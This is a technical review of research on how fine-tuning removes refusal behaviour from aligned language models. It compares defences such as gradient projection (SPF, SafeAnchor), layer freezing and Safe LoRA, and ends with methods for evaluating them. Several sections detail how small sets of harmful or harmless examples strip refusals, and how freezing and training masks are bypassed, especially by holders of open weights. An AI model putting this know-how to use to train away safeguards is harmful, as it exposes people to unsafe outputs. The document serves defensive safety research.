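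Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA might strengthen the coupling, which the overlap score doesn't capture, and they call the necessary calculation computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full matrix $\nabla g$, but the condition needs only its product with $g$, which two gradients on the same batch can approximate:

$$(\nabla g)\,g \approx \frac{g(\theta^*) - g(\theta^* - h g)}{h}$$

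for a tiny step $h$. Write $v$ for this product. The average of $(v \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x))^2$ over about a hundred safety examples estimates $v^{\top}Fv$, which is close to the squared coupling if $F$ really is low-rank. Rounding errors could make this unreliable in practice, but it seems well worth trying before anyone relies on the theory.

### Changes in curvature during fine-tuning

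In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues measured how curvature changes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra training on about 10,000 refusals and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. At each stage, they used 100 harmful prompts with refusals to compute the largest Fisher eigenvalue of each weight matrix.

The extra safety training reduced this curvature by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. When the procedure was repeated with a model trained on science questions, curvature for those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

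If curvature can change this much in 25 gradient steps, measurements of the aligned model's curvature soon become inaccurate. A trainer who used them to decide which layers needed the most protection would protect the last layer too little. But Guo and colleagues report only the size of the largest eigenvalue, not whether its eigenvector changed direction, and a fixed projection depends on that direction.

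The increase may also be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The estimate averages squared gradients on fixed refusals, and the gradient for a word grows as the model assigns that word less probability. If the probability $p$ of a word falls from 99% to 96.7%, $1 - p$ more than triples and its square rises about elevenfold. Anything that makes refusals less likely would therefore raise the estimate. The earlier flattening has a similar explanation. The 100 prompts came from the data used for the extra safety training, and the model had already learned those refusals.

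Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's internal state from before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words, and they conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change. The test can't support that conclusion, because the last layer's state already includes the effects of all the layers before it. Copying it would restore nearly the whole difference whichever layers had caused the change.

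Another of their results fits Springer and colleagues' theory better. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful training data, then fine-tuned the original Llama model on the 100 least similar. Attack success reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. With a second ranking method, the least suspicious examples gave 66.7%. So data that looks safe by its gradients can still damage refusal. But they didn't track those gradients during training, so a method that checks for conflict at every step might still have caught the problem.

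Short runs can also make a defence look better than it is. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, on models that had extra safety training and on which attacks initially succeeded 0% of the time.

| Model and extra safety training | Method | Attack success after 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, about 10,000 refusals | Ordinary, all weights | 59.6% | 67.6% |
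| | ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| | LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 safety examples | Ordinary, all weights | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| | ASAM | 18.7% | 52.1% |
| | LoRA | 0.1% | 21.2% |

Neither method protects chosen directions, so these results aren't evidence against projection. But LoRA seemed to solve the problem on Qwen after 100 examples and clearly had not after 5,000.

### The bound on safety drift in SPF

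Zhang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion from Springer and colleagues about projected training. SPF recomputes its safety directions whenever the task and safety gradients conflict, so it can follow them as they turn. With an ideal projection, the first-order change in safety loss is zero at every step, and only the effect of curvature remains:

$$L_s(\theta_{t+1}) - L_s(\theta_t) \le \frac{M_s\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert g'_t\rVert^2$$

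Here $t$ counts steps, $g'_t$ is the projected task gradient, and $M_s$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the safety loss. The same projected gradients also lower the task loss, so the sum of their squared lengths can't exceed a limit set by the total improvement on the task. Adding up $T$ steps, Zhang and colleagues get

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_s(\theta_T) - L_s(\theta_0)\big] \le M_s\,\eta\,\big[L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{task}}(\theta_T)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2} M_s M_{\text{task}}\,\eta^3\, T\sigma^2$$

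where $M_{\text{task}}$ limits the curvature of the task loss and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from batch to batch. The first term stops growing once the model has learned the task, which is a very different prediction from $t^4$.

The published noise term should be larger. The proof bounds the squared length of the average gradient, but training follows the noisy gradient of each batch, whose squared length is greater by up to $\sigma^2$. Including this difference adds $\tfrac{1}{2}M_s\eta^2T\sigma^2$, which is at least as large as the published noise term at any learning rate the proof allows. The total still shrinks as the learning rate falls, but it grows with the number of steps even after the task loss has levelled off.

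The bound is also loose. In the two-weight example with the loss $50(y + 0.25x^2)^2$ and steps of 0.01, it allows a safety loss of about 0.2 at $t = 0.2$. The actual loss is 0.00001 with the direction recomputed and 0.02 with no protection. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate $M_s$ for any of their models, so the formula shows how the risk depends on the learning rate but not its size.

The theoretical argument for SPF assumes plain gradient descent and a projection that removes the whole safety gradient at every step. The experiments used AdamW, applied the projection only when the safety and task gradients conflicted, and removed only the strongest safety directions. The evidence that SPF holds up in long training is therefore experimental.

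### Five, ten and twenty passes

Zhang and colleagues trained their models for up to 20 passes over the data and compared several defences that add safety examples. SafeTune mixes the examples into the task data, while Lisa alternates between training on the examples and training on the task data. BackdoorAlign attaches a secret trigger to the safety examples and later adds it to users' prompts. DeepAlign trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for which the rate was 1.5% before this training.

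| Method | Maths: 5 passes | 10 | 20 | Database queries: 5 passes | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| SafeTune | 4.5% | 8.4% | 13.5% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Lisa | 4.2% | 6.4% | 11.9% | 14.8% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| BackdoorAlign | 3.4% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 12.6% | 18.5% | 28.9% |
| DeepAlign | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

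Safety declined under every method as training continued. After 20 passes, SafeTune was only one point better than ordinary training on maths. The Mistral and Qwen models showed the same steady decline.

Zhang and colleagues report that with SPF, attack success quickly approached zero on all the datasets and stayed there, while Llama's maths accuracy remained above 84% throughout. The maths run made 20 passes over the data in batches of 64, or about 2,300 steps, so the protected model had plenty of time to drift. The paper shows these long runs as curves and doesn't report the variation between repeated runs, but the difference from the other methods is large.

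SPF's success is consistent with Springer and colleagues' argument, since SPF does roughly what they say a projection would have to do. It is still unclear how quickly a fixed projection becomes outdated. This comparison can't show that because every defence in the table works by adding safety data. An easy test would be to run SPF for 20 passes with the directions from the first step.

The ordinary runs don't resemble fourth-power growth either. On maths, attack success rose by 6.1 points in the first five passes and by 6.9 in the next fifteen. However, the theory describes the safety loss early in training, and five passes may already be too late to observe that stage. Attack success also doesn't change in proportion to the loss, because a model's tendency to refuse can weaken considerably before it gives its first harmful answer.

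### One task after another

A company may fine-tune the same model for medicine one year and for law the next. The safety directions found on the original model must then remain valid across several tasks, or someone must find them again.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 training examples per task. The method computes the main Fisher directions of a LoRA adapter from 500 safety examples, and about eight directions per layer account for 90% of the curvature. It projects the task gradient away from these directions, with a looser projection in layers where safety curvature is low. After each task, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to the safety examples, and briefly retrains the model if refusals fall by more than 5%.

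The table gives Llama's safety score after each task, on a scale from 0 to 100. It started at 91.4.

| Method | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeGrad looks fairly good after one task but poor after five, so a test on one task is weak evidence of how it performs under repeated use. SafeAnchor declined far more slowly, by about two points per task. Safe LoRA, applied after each task, scored 61.3 after the third. The order of the first three tasks hardly affected the final result.

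Each of these scores is the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias, so a model that stopped refusing altogether would lose at most 33 points as a result. Ordinary LoRA lost 66.5, so at least half of its decline came from truthfulness and bias. But refusal showed a similar pattern in a separate test, which added adversarial text to harmful prompts. After three tasks, models trained with SafeAnchor refused 78.4% of these prompts, compared with 54.6% for SafeGrad and 31.2% for ordinary LoRA.

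The comparison may also be unfair to SafeGrad, which originally computes a new safety gradient at every training step. Guo, Wu and Yiu say they recomputed it "per domain step", and if that means once per task, they tested a weaker version.

#### Stale directions

Guo, Wu and Yiu also ran SafeAnchor without updating the directions between tasks. The safety score after three tasks was 80.1, compared with 85.2 when the directions were updated. This is a clear difference, since the standard deviations across five runs were about one point. The old directions had therefore become less useful, but they still seemed to help. The penalty and the retraining remained active, so they may have partly compensated for the outdated directions.

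SafeAnchor's method of merging directions could weaken protection over a longer series. It puts the old and new directions side by side, each with length one, and keeps the combinations that account for 90% of the total. This favours directions that appear in both sets, regardless of how sensitive refusal is to them. A direction that strongly affects refusal could therefore be dropped if it appears in only one set.

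Protection can also weaken because SafeAnchor's directions are combinations of the numbers in the adapter's matrices $B$ and $A$, while the model's behaviour depends on their product $BA$. The same change to $B$ has a different effect once $A$ has changed. If the trainer starts a new adapter with different random values in $A$, the old directions may no longer describe the same changes to the model.

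#### Running out of room

If the trainer keeps every old direction and adds new ones, the space left for learning shrinks. Guo, Wu and Yiu warn that this could eventually exhaust the free directions, although they saw no sign of it after five tasks.

In their set-up, even 100 tasks that each added eight new directions would use up only 0.6% of the space, because a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers. Output directions run out sooner because there are only 4,096 of them. Maths accuracy fell noticeably when SPF protected 100 or more per matrix, and a trainer who added ten per task would reach 100 after ten tasks. SPF avoids this build-up by discarding the old directions each time.

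The choice of blocked directions can matter more than their number. Before adding the penalty and the retraining, Guo, Wu and Yiu compared a strict projection with the looser one. The strict projection blocked only a tiny share of the space, yet its average task score was 58.3, against 62.7 for ordinary LoRA. Loosening it raised the task score to 60.8 and the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4. A looser projection shouldn't improve safety if the blocked directions are the right ones. The strict projection may have forced the model off a curved path of safe settings, as freezing $y$ did in the last rows of the two-weight table.

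#### When the next trainer drops the mask

A mask or projection is part of the training program and is not stored in the finished weights. If one team fine-tunes a model with this protection and passes it to another team that trains without it, the second team's training can change the weights that the first team froze.

A model that refuses well after the first stage is unlikely to be much better protected in the second. Guo and colleagues' models with extra safety training refused every test prompt, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised attack success to 59.6% on the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals and to 85.7% on the one trained on 256 safety examples. Attack success reached 75.4% on the original Llama model, which had no extra safety training. It rose from 0% to 67.0% on a Llama model that learned safety through direct preference optimisation.

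The damage is easy to repair once noticed. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 restored refusal after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without retraining, making the model begin its answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% on the model trained on 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% on the other model. Guo and colleagues infer that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact and mainly disrupts the step from recognition to refusal.

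The repair had side effects in some models. With the Llama model trained on 10,000 refusals, it lowered accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test from 66.5% to 55.8% after full fine-tuning, but made almost no difference after LoRA training. If a team receives a model and doesn't know its history, testing refusal and adding a few safety examples if necessary is more practical than trying to find out which directions earlier trainers protected.

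## What happens when the training data contain harmful examples

Harmful examples are a harder test of a partly frozen model than harmless ones, because they train it directly to comply with harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses them to test layer freezing in six aligned models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (another chat model built on Llama), two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B.

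They trained LoRA adapters on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and ran each setting with three random seeds. The percentage ranges below show the spread across seeds. Each run made three passes over the data in batches of four, so 100 examples took 75 gradient steps. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase near the start and read as normal text. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, separately marked each answer as safe or unsafe. With nothing frozen, training on 100 examples cut the refusal rate from over 90% to 6% or less on every model.

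### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

The team first checked whether the damaged models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a linear classifier on the aligned model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. Across the six models, the classifier gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But its cut-off no longer worked well, and its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 tests.

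This seems to support Guo and colleagues' view that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harmful requests largely intact. But new classifiers trained on three base models, which had never learned to refuse, did almost as well as those trained on their aligned versions (91% to 94%, against 95% to 98%). Much of the recognition that survives therefore comes from learning to predict text, so its survival is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning has damaged refusal.

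The team ran the aligned and damaged models on the same text to find where the damage takes effect. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's whole internal state with the aligned model's, for the prompt and each new word of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers then finished the computation.

In Llama, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0, copying the state at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Copying it at layer 15 restored refusal on 77% to 91%, and at layer 18 on 90% to 93%. The recovery depth, which is the first measured layer where refusal reaches half its maximum, was layer 15 in all three runs. Copying the state from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusal.

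This made freezing look promising. Copying at layer 15 restored refusal even though the layers above it kept everything they had learned from the harmful examples, so the changes in those layers could not destroy refusal by themselves. If a trainer freezes layers 0 to 17, layer 18 receives exactly the same input for any given text as it does in the aligned model, which appears to give the same protection as copying.

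Freezing the lower layers is flawed because it changes what the upper layers learn. Suppose the lower layers contribute $a$ to refusal and the upper layers contribute $b$, and the model refuses when $a + b \ge 1$. Both start at 1, and harmful training continues until their sum is 0.

| Situation | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b$ | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful training | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
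| After training with nothing frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Same model, with the aligned model's $a$ copied in | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| After training with $a$ frozen | 1 | −1 | 0 | No |

In the copying test, $b$ fell only to 0 because $a$ also fell. When $a$ is frozen, training lowers $b$ until the model complies anyway.

### Freezing up to the recovery depth

The team froze every layer up to roughly the recovery depth and repeated the harmful training. As a control, they instead froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table shows the results after training on 100 harmful examples.

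| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal after, layers frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
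| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Freezing did not improve refusal, but it reduced the share of unsafe answers. The control had much less effect, so the benefit depended on which layers the team froze, not just how many. The reduction was small on Llama and large on OLMo-2-13B.

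The two measures disagree because many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Across the six models, such answers rose from 7% of the total with nothing frozen to 30% with the lower layers frozen. Nearly all were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, the Llama model with frozen lower layers repeated the request and added that doing this was illegal and unethical. Counting only refusal phrases would miss this benefit. Even with freezing, most answers from five of the six models were unsafe.

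### Where the damage went

The team then repeated the copying test on Llama models trained with different numbers of frozen layers.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in the three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

Some of this shift is automatic because frozen layers are identical in both models, so copying their state changes nothing and recovery can only occur higher up. However, with layers 0 to 17 of Llama frozen, recovery could have occurred at layer 18 but occurred about ten layers above the boundary. On the other five models, it occurred two to nine layers above the boundary, so the large jump may be specific to Llama.

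Copying in the opposite direction gave a consistent result. When the team copied the restricted model's layer-28 state into the aligned Llama, refusal fell from at least 93% to zero. When they copied the state from a model fine-tuned on harmless data instead, refusal fell only to between 78% and 85%.

As the team froze more of Llama's layers, the total size of the weight change fell to 0.55 times its unrestricted value. The average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times its unrestricted value, much as $b$ moves further in the example.

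Fine-tuning on harmful examples could remove most refusals even when very few layers were free to change. On Llama, training only the last layer cut refusal to 3% or less, although the classifier marked only 45% to 62% of answers as unsafe. The two OLMo-2 models were exceptions. With only the last layer free, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of harmful prompts and gave no unsafe answers. But when the first four layers were free, refusal fell to 32% or less on all six models and at least half the answers were unsafe, which is a problem for any method that protects only a middle band of layers.

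### Masking gradients at the published safety layers

A LoRA adapter can change the weights only in limited ways, so the team also trained Llama's full weights with a gradient mask on layers 0 to 17. The refusal rate was again 0% to 1%, and 67% to 85% of answers were unsafe, compared with 96% to 98% without the mask. The final training loss was almost the same with the mask (0.14 to 0.16) as without it (0.13 to 0.17), so the mask did little to keep the model from learning the harmful answers.

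They also masked the exact bands that Li, Yao and colleagues published for four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal rates were between 0% and 19%, compared with over 92% before training. Gemma-2B had the highest rates, at 12% to 19%, but masking an equally wide band higher up in the same model gave 4% to 15%. The published band was not clearly better than this control on any of the four models.

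This doesn't contradict Li, Yao and colleagues' own results, because they trained on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Protection that works with those kinds of data can still fail when the examples directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

### How much contamination freezing can withstand

Freezing could be very effective when the training data contained fewer harmful examples. The next table shows refusal rates in the smaller tests where unrestricted training removed most refusals.

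| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama, freezing still protected the model after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, but not after 25. On Yi, the control worked almost as well, so the choice of layers can't explain much of the protection. OLMo-2-13B kept refusing after 5 or 10 harmful examples even with nothing frozen, so those runs can't show whether freezing helps.

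When harmful examples get into training data by accident, there are usually only a few among many useful ones. The team therefore trained Llama on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest ordinary instructions.

| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, control | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
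| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

At 5%, freezing preserved most refusals, and the model refused none of the harmless test questions that sound dangerous. It still learned the task, with its average loss on new examples falling from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 for unrestricted training.

A provider should not treat 5% as a safe limit, because in these runs it meant only five harmful examples. The mixed results closely follow the purely harmful ones. Freezing worked with 5 or 10 harmful examples, had mostly failed by 15, and had collapsed by 25. This suggests that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the dataset. If so, the same freeze would probably fail on a 5,000-example dataset that is 5% harmful, since that would contain 250 harmful examples. Testing five harmful examples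 in a much larger dataset would help show whether the number or the share matters more.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from training without a defence. Only 1.3% of their combined maths and harmful data was harmful, but those 100 examples were enough to make Llama give harmful answers to nearly all the test prompts. Keeping the share of harmful examples small clearly doesn't protect a model if their number is still large. Freezing would be most useful after a filter has removed nearly all the harmful data.

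Other defences have been less sensitive to the share of harmful examples, but this can be because they block nearly all learning, harmful or not. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) varied the share from 5% to 50% on Qwen-3.5-4B and found that harmfulness hardly changed with Safe LoRA or AsFT. On school maths, however, both methods kept harmfulness low only by preventing the model from learning the task, and accuracy was near 15%.

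### Why SPF may succeed where freezing fails

SPF kept the success rate of attacks on Llama close to its starting value after fine-tuning on 100 purely harmful examples. Two features of its design could explain why it did much better than freezing.

SPF protects every weight matrix, whereas the freeze on Llama left layers 18 to 31 free to change in any direction. SPF also recomputes the safety gradient at every step, so it can adjust if changes in the upper layers start to weaken refusal, which a set of frozen layers chosen before training can't do.

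Results for other methods suggest that coverage may matter more than fresh gradients. GuardSpace uses a fixed projection and SafeGrad uses fresh gradients, but both cover every matrix they train, and both resisted contaminated data. Restricting SPF to layers 0 to 17 would show how much its coverage contributes.

The experiments also differed in severity, harmful examples, test prompts and judges. SPF's purely harmful run lasted about 10 gradient steps, whereas the full-weight freezing run lasted 75 at the same nominal learning rate. Zhang and colleagues did run longer tests. When they increased the number of passes over the harmful examples from 5 to 20, attack success on Llama rose from 4.6% to 26.4% with DeepAlign, the best of the defences that add safety data, and from 25.4% to 64.7% with SafeTune. Their claim that attack success quickly approached zero with SPF on every dataset is hard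 to reconcile with the 24.0% they report for Mistral after five passes.

On the combined maths and harmful data, SPF did slightly better than DeepAlign. Attack success was 0.0% with SPF and 1.5% with DeepAlign, but DeepAlign needed 256 safety examples while SPF needed one.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason to doubt defences that block selected changes. They limited how far the weights could move, which directions they could take, or how much the model's internal states could drift, and in each case harmful behaviour returned under longer training. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that many different weight changes can produce the same behaviour. Redundancy would also allow the bypass routes that Wei and colleagues suggested. But these tests did not include SPF or block the safety directions it recomputes, so they don't show that SPF would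 fail in the same way.

Lu and colleagues penalise changes in the model's final internal state on a few harmful prompts. The model uses this state to choose each word, so damage in any earlier layer can affect the answer only through it. They used eight such prompts while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for 20 passes on data that was 10% harmful. Across four tasks, an average of 5.7% of answers were unsafe, compared with 70.7% without a defence, and the average task score did not fall. Like GuardSpace, the method protects the later words of an answer less well, because the penalty applies only to the state at the end of the prompt.

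### Why a mask cannot bind someone who holds the weights

Even when a hosted service enforces the mask, a customer who wants to remove refusal can include enough harmful examples to overcome it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that refusal fell to zero under layer freezing and under one of the repair methods when trainers knew the defence and adapted to it.

If the provider publishes the weights, it loses even this limited control, because a mask or gradient projection exists only in the training program, and anyone who fine-tunes the weights can use a different program. Building the projection into an adapter doesn't help, since they can merge the adapter into the weights or add a new one without the projection.

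A safeguard for published weights has to survive training that its developer doesn't control. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) requires this and describes methods meant to make safeguards much harder to train away. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls this work promising but difficult to make robust. Some leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

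*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for such safeguards, notes that developers' papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while independent testers put the state of the art at several hundred. In its own tests, current defences of this kind were largely unsuccessful.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to build the barrier into the model by adding components that stop harmful examples from producing gradients. It acknowledges that the safeguard can fail if some harmful examples get through. The barrier still separated harmful from harmless prompts during further training on harmless data, but that test kept one of the added components frozen and allowed changes to only the last five of the model's original layers. Someone who has the weights can unfreeze that component and train more layers.

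## Testing whether a protection scheme works

A low attack success rate after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a protection scheme works. The model may have learned little of the new task, or the same training might have done little damage even without protection. Evaluators should first check that the scheme prevents changes to the protected weights or along the protected directions, then rule out simpler explanations for the refusals that survive.

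### Check that the protected part stays still

Save the weights, let the program complete one real training step, and subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the change $\Delta$. Checking the gradient instead would miss any movement that momentum, weight decay or rescaling adds afterwards. Under a mask, every frozen entry of $\Delta$ should be exactly zero. Under a projection $P$ onto the protected subspace, compute

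$$r = \frac{\lVert P\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta\rVert_F^2}$$

which is the share of the step's squared size inside that subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* uses the same ratio for finished updates. It should be zero apart from rounding errors.

A small value of $r$ can be misleading because even a random update has an $r$ of only 0.24% when ten of 4,096 output directions are protected. The test therefore needs an unprotected run for comparison, and $r$ should be far lower in the protected run. For a LoRA adapter, $\Delta$ should be the change in the product $BA$. If the subspace is fixed, the test should also measure $r$ for the total change since the start, because small leaks add up. If the scheme recomputes its directions or projects only when gradients conflict, the test should measure $r$ on the individual steps where the scheme projects.

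The next test is to find the safety directions again on the trained model and compare them with the original ones, using the overlap $\phi$ that Zhang and colleagues applied to safety gradients. This overlap needs to be compared with two reference values. The first is the overlap expected by chance, which is the larger subspace's dimension divided by the dimension of the whole space. The second is the overlap between the directions found by two searches on the aligned model before fine-tuning, each using different harmful prompts. If the second value is only 0.80, an overlap of 0.78 after training is no evidence that the directions moved.

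Directions can turn without any loss of safety. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) compared the subspace of an adapter's $B$ matrix before and after safety training on three models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The subspace turned by 41 to 54 degrees in ordinary training and by 10 to 13 degrees with a penalty on turning, but the penalty reduced performance somewhat. A more direct test is to recompute $r$ with the new directions, which measures how far training moved the weights along the directions that matter now. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks a similar quantity, the accumulated drift towards dangerous directions, throughout training. Recomputing $r$ at several checkpoints would show whether the drift begins before refusals disappear.

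### Compare the scheme with simpler explanations

The first control is ordinary fine-tuning from the same aligned model, with the same data and seeds as the protected run. If this control leaves refusal intact, the test can't show whether the scheme protects it. In its harmful-training tests, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* counted an attack as successful only if refusal fell to 20% or less. It excluded a Mistral model that refused 16% to 18% of harmful prompts before any attack.

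The second control freezes the same number of randomly chosen weights in each matrix, or removes a random subspace of the same dimension. A well-chosen restriction should do better than a random one. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) ran this control on a safety-training method that uses an estimated subspace. The random subspace also gave some improvement, but the model then refused 22% of harmless requests and lost general accuracy. *DataShield* (2026), which filters training data, uses a similar control that deletes the same number of examples at random.

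A random subspace of the same dimension isn't always an adequate control, because it may remove much less of the update than the scheme does. One repair in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* deletes the two strongest of an adapter's 16 singular directions. In Llama runs with 100 harmful examples, these two held about 69% of the update's squared size, whereas two directions picked at random would hold 12.5% on average. The third control is therefore the ordinary update, shrunk to the size that the scheme leaves. This control performed as well as the alignment filter against two adaptive attacks.

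The fourth control, a lower learning rate, is a strong one. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions and answers. Adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update cut attack success from 16.0% to 4.6%. The model's conversation score stayed about the same because they added passes over the data to make up for slower learning. Keeping a running average of the weights brought attack success down to about 3%, without any safety data. A protection scheme that lowers attack success from 16% to 5% in the same experiment does no better than well-chosen training settings.

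Another useful check is to train the model on its own answers to the same questions. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that this did much less damage to Llama-3.2-1B than training on answers written by people. If refusal falls sharply even with the model's own answers, the training set-up may be at fault, for example in how the program compresses the weights.

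### Compare methods at equal task performance

A lower learning rate can look safe only because the model has learned less. *DataRx* (2026) found that higher learning rates gave better accuracy on most tasks, and suggests that studies using low rates may have underestimated the safety risk. Strict masks and large protected subspaces can look safe for the same reason.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues followed their own recommendation to start from task performance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets. They trained each model on each dataset with four LoRA settings (rank 16 or 64, on two attention matrices or on every linear layer) for five passes, which gives 400 checkpoints. A program can check the answers for four of the tasks. The team also gave the models 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and used Llama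 Guard to find unsafe answers.

They then applied Safe LoRA to the same adapters. The table shows task accuracy and then the share of unsafe answers, both in percent, for the two larger models. The ordinary row always shows the most accurate checkpoint.

| Task | Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Before fine-tuning | 45.9 / 5.1 | 44.4 / 6.8 |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 68.5 / 6.9 | 76.8 / 7.0 |
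| | Safe LoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7 / 2.5 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Science questions | Before fine-tuning | 48.1 / 5.1 | 23.7 / 6.8 |
| | Ordinary LoRA | 74.1 / 3.6 | 77.7 / 5.7 |
| | Safe LoRA, safest checkpoint | 67.7 / 3.3 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 69.9 / 6.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

Judging by safety alone would favour the Llama maths model with 2.5% unsafe answers, even though it had lost most of what it learned in training. The most accurate Safe LoRA version is better evidence for the method, since it more than halved the unsafe answers while losing less than one point of accuracy. On science questions, however, the most accurate version was less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA for both models. The method's value therefore depends on the task, and a test on maths alone would not have shown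 this.

The comparison still favours Safe LoRA in one respect, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues searched its checkpoints for the safest one but didn't do the same for ordinary LoRA. One of the 20 ordinary checkpoints for each model and task might have been nearly as accurate and much safer. The lowest of many scores is also partly luck, so a checkpoint's published score should come from different prompts than those used to select it.

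A fairer procedure is to vary the strength of each method, save many checkpoints, plot unsafe answers against task accuracy, and compare the methods at the same accuracy. For a projection, the strength is the number of protected directions. Zhang and colleagues found that training time rose significantly with that number, so the plot should come with a record of the compute used.

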